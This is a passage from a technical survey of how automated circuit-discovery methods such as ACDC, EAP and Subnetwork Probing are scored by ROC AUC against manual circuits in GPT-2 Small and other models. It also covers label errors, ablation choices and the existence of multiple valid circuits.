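The same calculations work for nodes, with each head or MLP labelled by whether it belongs to the circuit. Conmy and colleagues also report node-level curves because HISP and Subnetwork Probing select nodes, so edge-level scoring penalises them for including connections they cannot exclude.

Node-level scoring is more lenient because it ignores how the components connect. Take the eight heads that Heimersheim and Janiak tested for Docstring, with all 464 of their edges. Six of these heads are in the 37-edge reference circuit. Assuming that the 464 edges include all 37, the two levels give the following scores for the same candidate:

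| Level | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 6/6 = 100% | 2/26 = 8% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Edges | 37/37 = 100% | 427/1,340 = 32% | 37/464 = 8% |

The candidate identifies the right heads but barely distinguishes the connections between them that matter from those that don't. The first row is relevant to a study concerned only with which heads take part, while the second is relevant to a claim about how information moves through the model.

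Conmy and colleagues describe the edge-level and node-level results as broadly similar, but ACDC's area on Greater-Than, for example, rises from 0.461 when they score edges to 0.766 when they score nodes. One likely reason is that a component can count as found even when most of its edges are missing. They consider node-level scoring less appropriate for ACDC, which selects edges.

The choice of level also matters when researchers test a circuit's performance by running it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core set of edges that ACDC had selected. When they kept only those edges, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across their models. When they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The added edges raised accuracy by 0.22 for Pythia-70m and by 0.85 for Pythia-1.4b. These are accuracies rather than areas under a curve,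 but they show how much a circuit can gain from edges that the method never selected.

### Common errors

Running the scoring code on the ten-edge example is a quick first test. It should return 0.833 for the full ranking, and 0.667 or 0.792 for the three cuts, depending on how the code joins them. Other mistakes appear only with real scores and labels:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Sorting by signed effect | Many reference edges are at the very bottom, and the area changes sharply with absolute values |
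| Dividing wrong edges by the size of the candidate instead of by *N* | Small candidates have a large FPR (on IOI, a 500-edge candidate cannot exceed 1.6%) |
| Taking scores and labels from different graphs | *P* + *N* differs from the number of scored edges, or the TPR stays below 1 when the candidate is the whole graph |
| Leaving out the end points | The curve does not start at (0, 0) or does not reach (1, 1) |
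| Breaking ties by the order in which edges are stored | Shuffling the edges before sorting changes the area |
| Comparing a full ranking with a few separate candidates | The gap between methods shrinks when the researcher scores both at the same circuit sizes |
| Joining one method's points with steps and another's with lines | Recomputing both areas with one rule changes the gap between the methods |
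| Comparing an edge-level area with a node-level one | The two studies report different values of *P* and *N* for the same task and model |

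## What the published comparisons found

The first AUCs against manual circuits date from 2023. Their ranking of methods is out of date because they predate EAP-IG, which Seth and colleagues recommend as a default. But later researchers relied on them when deciding which methods to compare, and they show how much the score can change when only a setting is changed.

### ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP

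Conmy and colleagues scored three methods on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and on two tiny models compiled from known programs. They used 50 prompts for IOI and 100 for Greater-Than. The corrupted Docstring prompts had random variable names in both the function definition and the documentation. For each method, they swept the setting that controls circuit size and drew the ROC curve with pessimistic steps.

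These are the edge-level areas when the metric was KL divergence and the replacement values came from corrupted prompts:

| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |

ACDC leads on all three tasks. Its lead over Subnetwork Probing is between 0.045 and 0.047 each time, and its lead over HISP ranges from 0.080 to 0.177. Conmy and colleagues repeated the comparison with each task's own metric (logit difference or probability difference) and with zeros as the replacement value:

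| Replacement | Metric | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Task metric | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Corrupted | Task metric | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Corrupted | Task metric | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
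| Zeros | KL divergence | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zeros | Task metric | Docstring | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Zeros | Task metric | Greater-Than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| Zeros | Task metric | IOI | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

On IOI, ACDC's AUC falls from 0.869 to 0.589 when logit difference replaces KL divergence, and to 0.539 when zeros replace the corrupted values. Across the twelve combinations in the two tables, ACDC scores highest in seven, HISP in four and Subnetwork Probing in one. Four of ACDC's seven highest scores are on Docstring. On IOI, it scores highest only with KL divergence and corrupted values.

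The leading method still depended on the metric when nodes were scored instead of edges, although scoring nodes should have been fairer to the two methods that select them. With corrupted values and KL divergence, ACDC again led on all three tasks (0.950, 0.890 and 0.880, in the order of the first table). With the task metrics, Subnetwork Probing led on all three (0.941, 0.811 and 0.797). HISP scored lower on nodes than on edges for both GPT-2 Small tasks, dropping from 0.789 to 0.668 on IOI with KL divergence.

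Two claims by Conmy and colleagues do not match their tables, which are the better guide. They name a compiled model that reverses lists among the tasks on which ACDC beats both other methods. This is true with zeros, but with corrupted values ACDC scores 0.200 on that model and HISP scores 0.577. They also write that ACDC works better on Docstring with the task metric than with KL divergence. This too is true only with zeros. With corrupted values, KL divergence is slightly ahead, at 0.982 to 0.972, so neither metric has a clear advantage on Docstring.

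HISP's task-metric scores are identical to three decimals under corrupted values and zeros for every task, although its formula differs between the two. The same scores may have ended up in both tables, in which case HISP only appears unaffected by the replacement value. Its KL figures are also hard to explain. HISP's gradient, like EAP's, is zero with this metric, so every component should tie under the published formula. Either the code differed slightly from that formula, or HISP was ranking components by rounding error.

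Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is competitive with the gradient-based methods but not robust, and that the evidence on whether it beats Subnetwork Probing overall is mixed.

### Gaps of a few hundredths

ACDC leads Subnetwork Probing by about 0.05, but the tables report a single value per cell with no spread, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from chance. Repeating the sweeps on fresh prompts, and with ACDC testing the heads in a different order, would have shown this.

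The number of reference edges, *P*, helps show how fragile the gap is. With a full ranking, each reference edge contributes at most 1/*P* to the area. On Docstring, this maximum is 1/37, or 0.027, so a gap of 0.045 could come from two edges moving from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. A single edge matters far less on Greater-Than, where *P* is 262. But 28 of those edges are in the reference circuit because of the compromise over queries, and together they contribute up to 0.11, so that one labelling decision could outweigh the whole gap between the two methods.

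Three tasks is also a very small sample, and two of them use the same model. Even if two methods were equally good, with an even chance of leading on each task, one of them would lead on all three a quarter of the time.

The effects of the settings are large enough to take more seriously than the differences between methods. Changing the metric lowers ACDC's AUC by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on Greater-Than, several times its lead over Subnetwork Probing. The size of these drops is uncertain, partly because pessimistic steps penalise a sweep that yields few useful points. Still, a report of an ACDC score that doesn't name the metric and the replacement value omits settings that usually affect the score more than the choice of method does.

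Some later work overstated the differences in the 2023 ranking. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues left Subnetwork Probing and HISP out of their experiments in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, on the grounds that Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. That is a reasonable description of HISP with KL divergence, but not of Subnetwork Probing, which trailed ACDC by 0.05 in ROC AUC in ACDC's best setting and beat it on both GPT-2 Small tasks with the task metrics.

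### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC on the same three language-model tasks. They ran ACDC once with KL divergence and once with the task metrics, but ran EAP only with the task metrics. On Docstring, they also scored a ranking produced by exact patching.

Syed and colleagues report that EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks and the highest average, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the third task. They conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods, partly because it needs much less computation.

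The word "all" is too broad, because the experiments did not score HISP or Subnetwork Probing against EAP. The claim depends instead on ACDC having beaten both. The earlier tables show that this ordering does not hold on IOI and Greater-Than with the task metrics, which are the metrics EAP uses. HISP, which is close to attribution patching on nodes, had already beaten ACDC by 0.836 to 0.589 on IOI and by 0.706 to 0.461 on Greater-Than. It was therefore less surprising than it seemed that a gradient ranking outscored ACDC.

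Some of EAP's advantage may come from its complete ranking, since ACDC loses area under the curve wherever its thresholds leave a gap. Another possible reason is that EAP can keep edges that hurt performance, while ACDC with a task metric removes them. If this were the main reason, ACDC should do better when it removes an edge only if the logit difference moves by less than *τ* in either direction. Conmy and colleagues had tried this two-sided version on IOI, and it scored even lower than the ordinary one. The difference in how the methods treat harmful edges is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, at least on IOI.

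### How a weak estimate can still rank well

Syed and colleagues tested how closely EAP approximates exact patching by plotting its attribution scores for the Docstring edges against the effects measured by exact patching. The *R*² was 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52, which is weak for two quantities that are meant to be equal.

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues take this to mean that EAP estimates effects at about twice their true size. That may be right for some edges, but the slope is not good evidence for it. For an ordinary least-squares line,

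slope = correlation × (spread of one set of scores / spread of the other),

so with a correlation of 0.52, a slope of 0.531 means that the two spreads are nearly equal. A slope of about a half is what noise alone would produce.

Syed and colleagues have better evidence from individual edges that edge attribution patching (EAP) overestimates effects. For a few outliers, they moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and recorded the logit difference along the way. It changed steeply at first and then flattened, so EAP's straight-line estimate was too large. In one case, corrupting the edge raised the logit difference slightly, and EAP predicted a much larger rise. The further failures they examined all involved edges that leave the embeddings. They suspect that the curvature arises because a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

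Such a poor estimate could recover manual circuits well mostly because the AUC, unlike *R*², depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. Even reordering the circuit edges among themselves does not change the AUC.

Outliers also have little effect on the AUC. Docstring has 37 reference edges and 1,340 others, which makes 49,580 pairs. If EAP wrongly ranks one of the others first, at worst this reverses 37 pairs and lowers the area by 0.0007. The same edge could lower *R*² substantially, because *R*² is based on squared errors. The scores on IOI are consistent with this, since circuit edges tended to score further from zero and only six edges outside the manual circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

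This explains how EAP can come close to exact patching despite its errors, but not why it would beat ACDC, which differs from EAP in both its search procedure and its measurements. Ranking edges by their exact effects shows what difference the approximation alone makes, but Syed and colleagues had enough compute to do this only on Docstring. The *R*² of 0.27 also comes from Docstring's much smaller model, and could be higher or lower on GPT-2 Small. A researcher who needs the size of an edge's effect, rather than a shortlist of edges, still needs to patch that edge.

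### Running ACDC after EAP

Syed and colleagues based their advice to run ACDC after EAP on a single experiment. They varied the two methods' thresholds independently on Docstring, compared the resulting circuits with the ROC curve for EAP alone, and found that the combination did better.

ACDC cannot restore edges that EAP dropped, so any gain must come from removing edges that EAP wrongly kept. Such a gain is plausible because exact patching can reveal edges whose importance EAP overestimated.

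The size of the gain is harder to judge. Varying two thresholds produces a grid of circuits, and the more circuits a researcher tries, the more likely it is that some land above the EAP curve by luck. Syed and colleagues also summarised the combinations by the highest value of Youden's *J*, which uses the labels to select the best circuit. The test covered only the smallest of the three graphs, where running ACDC on every edge is already practical, so it provides little evidence about GPT-2 Small, where a shortlist would save far more computation.

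### Head codes without patching

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) used the same three circuits to test a method that finds circuits without patching. O'Neill and Bui trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a few active features, on the outputs of the attention heads. Ten prompts were enough, half of them showing the behaviour and half lacking it. They used the most active feature as a code for what each head was doing on each prompt, and counted a head as part of the circuit if enough of its codes appeared only on the prompts that show the behaviour. The whole process took under 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small.

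O'Neill and Bui report higher AUCs than ACDC, HISP and Subnetwork Probing on every task, at both node and edge level, except that ACDC scored higher on Docstring edges. They ran their own method five times and give the standard deviation, which the 2023 comparisons did not do. But two features of the comparison favour their method.

One published comparison averaged each older method's score over KL divergence and the task metric. If the inputs were Conmy and colleagues' figures for corrupted values, averaging would lower ACDC's edge-level score from 0.869 to 0.729 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.657 on Greater-Than. A researcher who had read the 2023 paper would have used KL divergence alone.

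The "edge-level" scores are also for different tasks. O'Neill and Bui count how often pairs of heads have codes that occur together only when the behaviour is present, but they use the counts to decide whether each *head* is in the circuit. Their score is for labelling the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, while ACDC's is for labelling 32,923 edges, so the node-level comparison is more meaningful.

At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, the method's IOI circuit had 40 heads, compared with 26 in the manual circuit, so at least 14 were false positives. For Greater-Than, the method kept 29 heads, compared with 9 in the manual circuit by the paper's count, so at least 20 were false positives and precision was at most 31%. The method did find both Negative Name Mover Heads, which ACDC finds only at very low thresholds.

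The most telling result is probably from a simple baseline included as a check. It ranked heads by the size of the difference between their average output on prompts with the behaviour and on prompts without it. With around 500 examples, it reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and Greater-Than, even though it involves no intervention and ignores the model's answer. Conmy and colleagues' node-level scores for ACDC on these tasks, 0.880 and 0.890, are not much higher, though their nodes include more than heads. The baseline was unreliable on Docstring, where more examples made it worse. Still, a method can evidently reach an AUC in the low 0.80s on heads without any information about what causes the output.

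The new method's results also depended on the choice of prompts. On Greater-Than, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds of contrasting prompt. The highest scores came from prompts describing an impossible event, which lasts from 1523 to a year beginning with 14. Prompts with a starting year ending in 01, as in the original study of the circuit, scored lower. O'Neill and Bui used the highest-scoring kind for their main results, but they could identify it only because they had the labels.

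### From manual circuits to other measures

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues also used standard tasks to test Edge Pruning, their method that learns a mask for every edge by gradient descent. But they judged it mainly by faithfulness and moved overlap with manual circuits to an appendix. Michael Hanna and two colleagues argued the same year that faithfulness is a better test than overlap.

The change of measure can reverse a ranking. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, Bhaskar and colleagues had each method find a circuit with about 3.4% of the model's edges, roughly the size of the manual one, from 200 examples:

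| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 seconds |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 seconds |

Syed and colleagues found that EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on average. Here EAP's circuit is much further from the model's behaviour. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the prompts differ and this result covers one circuit size instead of a whole curve. But a good AUC for EAP evidently did not guarantee that a circuit of a useful size would match the model's behaviour.

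The more recent studies mostly do without manual circuits. In 2025, Lasy and colleagues and Rai and colleagues judged their circuits by faithfulness, on tasks with no standard manual circuit to score against. Tan and colleagues still reported AUCs in 2026. These few papers can't establish how common AUC scoring now is.

Seth and colleagues' 2026 toolkit includes IOI and Greater-Than among its sixteen built-in tasks, but none of its six standard diagnostics compares a circuit with a manually identified one. Two measure faithfulness under different interventions. The other four test whether the circuit holds up under new corruptions, outperforms random circuits of the same size, transfers to a related task, and stays the same when discovery runs on a different sample of prompts. The last of these computes the overlap between two sets of components, but both sets come from the same automated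 method.

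## Where manual circuits fail as ground truth

When a discovery method disagrees with a manual circuit about an edge, the method's AUC falls, even though for some edges the manual circuit is more likely than the method to be wrong.

### Missing and superfluous heads

Head 1.0 in the Docstring circuit is the clearest known omission. Heimersheim and Janiak left it out of the eight heads they tested, but later added it because it improved the circuit's performance. ACDC also found it in a run that returned only 34 edges. Conmy and colleagues say this run was the first to show where the head belongs in the circuit. The 37-edge reference circuit still omits it, so every edge into or out of the head counts as a false positive.

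The evidence on IOI heads 9.2 and 11.11 is much weaker. ACDC included both at a low threshold, but neither is among the manual circuit's 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues call such heads "extraneous", which assumes that the manual circuit is right. At a threshold that low, ACDC keeps edges with tiny effects, so the two heads may be noise, or they may make a small but real contribution that Wang and colleagues missed. To test this, one could add each head to the manual circuit and check whether the result reproduces the model's output more closely.

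Manual circuits can also contain parts that do nothing for the task. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are examples. They were among the eight heads that Heimersheim and Janiak tested, but Conmy and colleagues, who include Heimersheim, left them out of the reference circuit in the ACDC paper. Labels based on the original list of eight would have included two wrong positives. Heimersheim and Janiak later added three heads, and if all three belong to the circuit, three of the other 24 labels were wrong too.

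Whether a part is superfluous can depend on what the circuit is supposed to describe. Eight of the 26 IOI heads are Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues identified by knocking out the ordinary Name Movers. A method that patches one edge at a time in the intact model will probably rank many of the backup heads' edges low. Those low rankings are a mistake if the circuit should include backup components, but not if it should include only what the model normally uses.

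However, the known errors in the manual circuits mostly concern supporting parts. ACDC's 34-edge Docstring circuit included all four heads with the main roles (1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6).

### Agreement through a shared method

Researchers found all three language-model circuits by patching, and most of the methods scored against them either patch or estimate the effects of patching. ACDC automates the researchers' own procedure of working back from the output. For IOI and Docstring, Conmy and colleagues also reused the corrupted prompts from the original studies.

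If researchers and an automated method both rely on activation patching, they can miss the same edge, and their shared error then counts as a correct answer in the AUC. For example, when two heads can replace each other, patching either one alone has little effect, so both the researchers and the automated method can miss the heads' edges.

ACDC's own scores suggest that the match between methods matters. With KL divergence as the metric, its AUC on all three language-model tasks was higher with values from corrupted prompts, which the original researchers had also used in their search, than with zeros. On two tiny models compiled from known programs, the reference circuits consisted of the edges that the model needs when zeros replace the missing values. There ACDC scored a perfect 1.000 with zeros, but only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted values. In each case it scored higher when it used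 the same kind of replacement as the people who defined the reference circuit. (Zeros are also a cruder intervention in language models, which probably explains part of the drop there.)

The strongest defence of the manual circuits is that they do not depend on patching alone. Wang and colleagues also examined the Name Movers' weights and knocked out all three heads together, which ACDC does not do. O'Neill and Bui's method, which doesn't patch anything, still scored well against the same circuits, which would be unlikely if the circuits reflected only the peculiarities of patching. But its scores were for labelling heads, so they are little evidence of whether the individual edges are right.

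### The effect of random label errors

If label errors are random, a simple formula gives their effect on the AUC. Let *A* be the AUC a method would get against the real circuit, *a* the share of edges labelled positive that don't belong to the circuit, and *b* the share of edges labelled negative that do.

The observed AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge with a positive label outranks a randomly chosen edge with a negative label. Because some labels are wrong, there are four kinds of pairs:

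| Edge labelled positive | Edge labelled negative | Share of pairs | Chance that the edge labelled positive ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really in the circuit | really outside | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| really in the circuit | really in the circuit | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| really outside | really outside | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| really outside | really in the circuit | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

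The two values of 1/2 depend on the errors being random. When they are random, a mislabelled edge is typical of its true group, so it is equally likely to rank above or below another edge in that group.

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the four rows gives the observed AUC. With *A* written as 0.5 + *d*, the constant parts add up to 0.5, and the rest is *d* × [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*], which simplifies to *d* × (1 − *a* − *b*). Therefore

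observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − 0.5).

Suppose *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.01 and the true AUC is 0.95. The observed AUC is then 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 0.86. A perfect method would score only 0.895. On IOI, these rates would mean that 208 of the 1,041 reference edges don't belong and that 319 edges that do belong are missing.

The AUC is insensitive to edges missing from the reference circuit. If 1% of the negative labels on Greater-Than are wrong, 327 edges are missing from a reference circuit that has only 262. More than half of the real circuit would be absent, yet a perfect method would still score 0.995 if all the positive labels were right. Each wrong positive label lowers the AUC much more because there are so few positives. The original list of eight Docstring heads wrongly included two heads (*a* = 2/8) and left out three of the other 24 that belonged (*b* = 3/24),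 so a perfect ranking of the heads would be expected to score about 0.81.

Random errors shrink the gap between two methods by the same factor, 1 − *a* − *b*, but on average they do not change which method scores higher. The formula holds for full rankings and for ROC points joined by straight lines, but only roughly for the pessimistic steps that Conmy and colleagues used.

### Errors that favour one method

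Real label errors are unlikely to be random. A researcher tends to miss an edge because its effect is small or because another part of the model can replace it, and both also make the edge hard for a patching program to find.

Suppose the real circuit has four edges, A, B, C and D, and six other edges lie outside it. The researcher missed D because another part of the model can take over its role. One method also misses edges with such backups and ranks D last, while a better method ranks D first.

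| Ranking | AUC against the real circuit | AUC against the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, six others, D | 18/24 = 0.75 | 21/21 = 1.00 |
| D, A, B, C, six others | 24/24 = 1.00 | 18/21 = 0.86 |

One wrong label out of ten reverses the ranking of the two methods. The formula for random errors would have predicted 0.71 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

The Docstring results suggest errors of this kind. Under the formula, even a perfect ranking could reach ACDC's AUC of 0.982 only if *a* + *b* is at most 0.036. That allows at most one wrong edge among the 37 positives, or about 48 missing edges if all the positives are right. But the 37-edge circuit performs badly when run alone, and the 98-edge circuit that did better has at least 61 edges that the smaller one lacks. If most of those 61 matter, more edges are missing than random errors would allow. The AUC is probably still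 high because the missing edges are mostly weak, and ACDC also ranks them below the labelled edges.

Edges wrongly included in the reference circuit can also raise a method's AUC. Connections between heads and MLPs make up about two-thirds of the IOI reference circuit, and they are included because of a coding rule rather than separate experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily across tasks because they consist largely of the same MLPs. A method that ranked MLP connections high on every task could therefore do well on IOI without finding much that is specific to IOI. Recomputing the AUC without the MLP edges is an easy way to check for this.

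### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

Label errors are one problem, and verifying that a manual circuit works is another. Researchers usually do this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring its faithfulness. Miller and colleagues retested published circuits, changing only the details of the ablation.

Of the six choices they identify, the following three differ noticeably between the three manual circuits and the ACDC study that scored methods against them:

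| Study | What the researchers replaced | Replacement value | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | heads (paths during discovery) | mean | specific |
| Greater-Than | paths between heads and MLPs | corrupted prompt | all |
| Docstring | heads | another prompt | all (specific during discovery) |
| ACDC | edges between heads and MLPs | corrupted prompt | all |

The direction of the patch and the part of the model it covers also matter. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore clean values inside it. Both tests compare the result with the full model, but in the second, restored components also send clean information along edges outside the circuit, so the test doesn't isolate the circuit.

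Wang and colleagues obtained the 87% they reported for IOI by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those not in their diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, still using mean ablation and specific token positions, the average was close to 150%. The extra connections must, on balance, have lowered the logit difference.

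Tests of the same circuit have given scores of 79%, 87% and about 150%, counting the version that Conmy and colleagues coded. The circuit is supposed to reproduce the model, but at 150% it prefers the correct name far more strongly than the model does, so that score is not better than 87%. Miller and colleagues find the 150% score concerning because it comes from the edge-level test at specific positions, which is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

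Several smaller changes to the IOI test also moved the score:

- Using values from individual corrupted prompts instead of means lowered it, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of the ones the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Computing the means over more prompts raised it.
- Prompts in which the answer is the second name mentioned scored higher than those in which it is the first.
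- Averaging the percentage for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by the other, raised it.

The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

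The circuit's performance also varies from prompt to prompt, which the 87% average doesn't show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model itself barely favored one answer over another on those prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

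The Docstring circuit was just as sensitive to the test method. Heimersheim and Janiak found that the correct variable name got the highest score 58% of the time for the circuit and 56% for the full model, in a test that also replaced whole heads. When edges were ablated instead, the circuit did much better with means than with values from other prompts. Miller and colleagues write that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had run the edge-level test with values from other prompts, and more if they had run it with means. Keeping the heads active only at the specified token positions also lowered the score considerably, which suggests that the circuit's heads are important at other positions too.

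A third circuit shows more clearly why means and corrupted values give such different results. It helps Pythia-2.8b, an open model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than chance. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those values carry information about the wrong sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% in that test. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

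Some of these choices arguably have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and that those who specify token positions should use those positions in the test too. By that standard, the original IOI and Docstring tests did not test connections strictly enough. But the choice between means and corrupted values remains open, and it can change the result greatly.

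### Why prompts alone do not determine a circuit

Miller and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a set of prompts does not determine a single correct circuit. They demonstrate this on a compiled model, where the program that the network runs is known.

The model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Its second attention layer receives an edge directly from the input and uses only the position of each letter from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge is unnecessary under this test. Replacing the value with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the model, so the edge is essential under that test. Both results are correct for the same prompts.

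Conmy and colleagues used the edges that are necessary when activations are replaced with zeros as the reference circuit, but the three methods they scored against it replaced activations with values from other prompts. Miller and colleagues instead scored ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP against the edges that are necessary when the replacement values come from other prompts. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, both on this model and on one that reverses lists. Miller and colleagues had also changed Subnetwork Probing and HISP to select edges instead of nodes, as ACDC already did, so the new labels don't account for all of the improvement in those two methods.

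Conmy and colleagues knew about the problem with positions and describe a workaround that randomises the position information in the corrupted inputs. Their scores with corrupted values were still low, so either those runs did not use the workaround or it was not enough.

For IOI, the corresponding question is whether the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model expect a name. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zeros if it should, and with means over similar prompts if the circuit should take that context as given. A researcher can choose either answer and look for the circuit that fits it, but can't treat a circuit found under one answer as the correct result for a method that uses the other.

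### Several circuits for one task

There may be more than one good circuit even when the prompts, metric and ablation are fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the most detailed test of this in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated five with different random words.

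They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. The copying rule is the same in every condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of words per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced the 75 circuits.

The circuits differed even when only the sample of words changed. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet in every model, circuits tested on another sample from their own band averaged 99–102% of their original accuracy.

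Circuits from different bands differed slightly more, which could mean that the model handles rare and common words differently. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the extra edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, so the extra edges evidently helped with copying in general. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the complete circuits.

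Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same analysis did find a difference in these six models, since edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

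However, the circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their experiments cover a single model family and rely mainly on ACDC. They say their evidence supports both that extraction is unstable and that several sufficient subgraphs exist, but does not establish that the model contains several independent mechanisms.

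This would seriously affect scoring. Two circuits from the same band in the largest model shared, on average, 38.5% of the edges that appear in either one. If two such circuits are the same size and one is used as the reference, the other has a true-positive rate of only about 56%, and about 44% of its edges count as wrong. Joining its single point on the ROC plot to the corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.77, even though the circuit does the task about as well as the reference.

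*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that this should be expected in large models, and offers a proof that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task. The number of possible subgraphs grows so fast that many of them must produce almost the same final vector. In a simplified example, 30 edges each add between 0 and 0.2 to the logit difference. These edges have about a billion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 6. Dividing that range into steps of 0.001 puts about 179,000 subsets in each step on average. If the correct answer leads by a comfortable margin, differences this small do not change the prediction. But the argument doesn't show that these subgraphs are equally good explanations, since some may reach the right total by coincidence.

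Evidence also suggests that no single set of edges fits every IOI prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. A single list of 1,041 edges may therefore combine several circuits.

Manual circuits may be better ground truth for tasks that a model does well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests subsets of neurons in pre-trained models from three families, and reports that alternative circuits are common when the model is unsure of its answer but less common when it is confident. GPT-2 Small almost always prefers the correct name on IOI, so its IOI circuit might have fewer alternatives, if this result about neurons also holds for edges. Some edges are also fairly stable. Of the edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in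 all five conditions, 57–82% appeared in every extraction, depending on the model. A reference circuit limited to such edges would be smaller but more reliable.

### What imperfect labels can still show

The labels still have some value despite these problems. If the labeling errors are random, a method with a true AUC of 0.5 still scores 0.5 on average, so a score well above 0.5 is evidence of some agreement with the correct labels.

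Imperfect labels can also distinguish between methods if the gap in AUC is large enough, even when the errors are not random. Both labels are correct in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the pairs. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.01, that share is 79.2%, so pairs with a wrong label can account for a gap of at most 0.208. On Greater-Than, with zero ablation and KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored 0.701 and Subnetwork Probing 0.163, a gap of 0.538. Errors at those rates could not explain all of that gap, although having too few points on a stepped curve might explain some of it. They could easily explain ACDC's lead of less than 0.05 in its best setting.

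A low score doesn't show whether the method or the reference circuit is at fault. The low scores on the compiled models looked like failures of the methods until Miller and colleagues changed the reference. A researcher who gets a low score should check which edges caused it before rejecting the method. It would be a serious failure to miss the Name Movers on IOI, because several kinds of experiment support their role, but not to miss an MLP edge that is in the reference circuit only because of a coding rule.

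Conmy and colleagues, who introduced this way of scoring, write that their ground truth is "not 100% reliable" and that this limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the scores. They also measured circuits in ways that need no manual labels. Syed and colleagues add that nobody can use the score on a task that people don't yet understand, and that imperfect manual circuits make the measurement noisier. Imperfect circuits probably also bias the score towards methods that work the way the original researchers did, and averaging over more tasks would reduce the noise but not remove this bias.

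## Checking a result without a manual circuit

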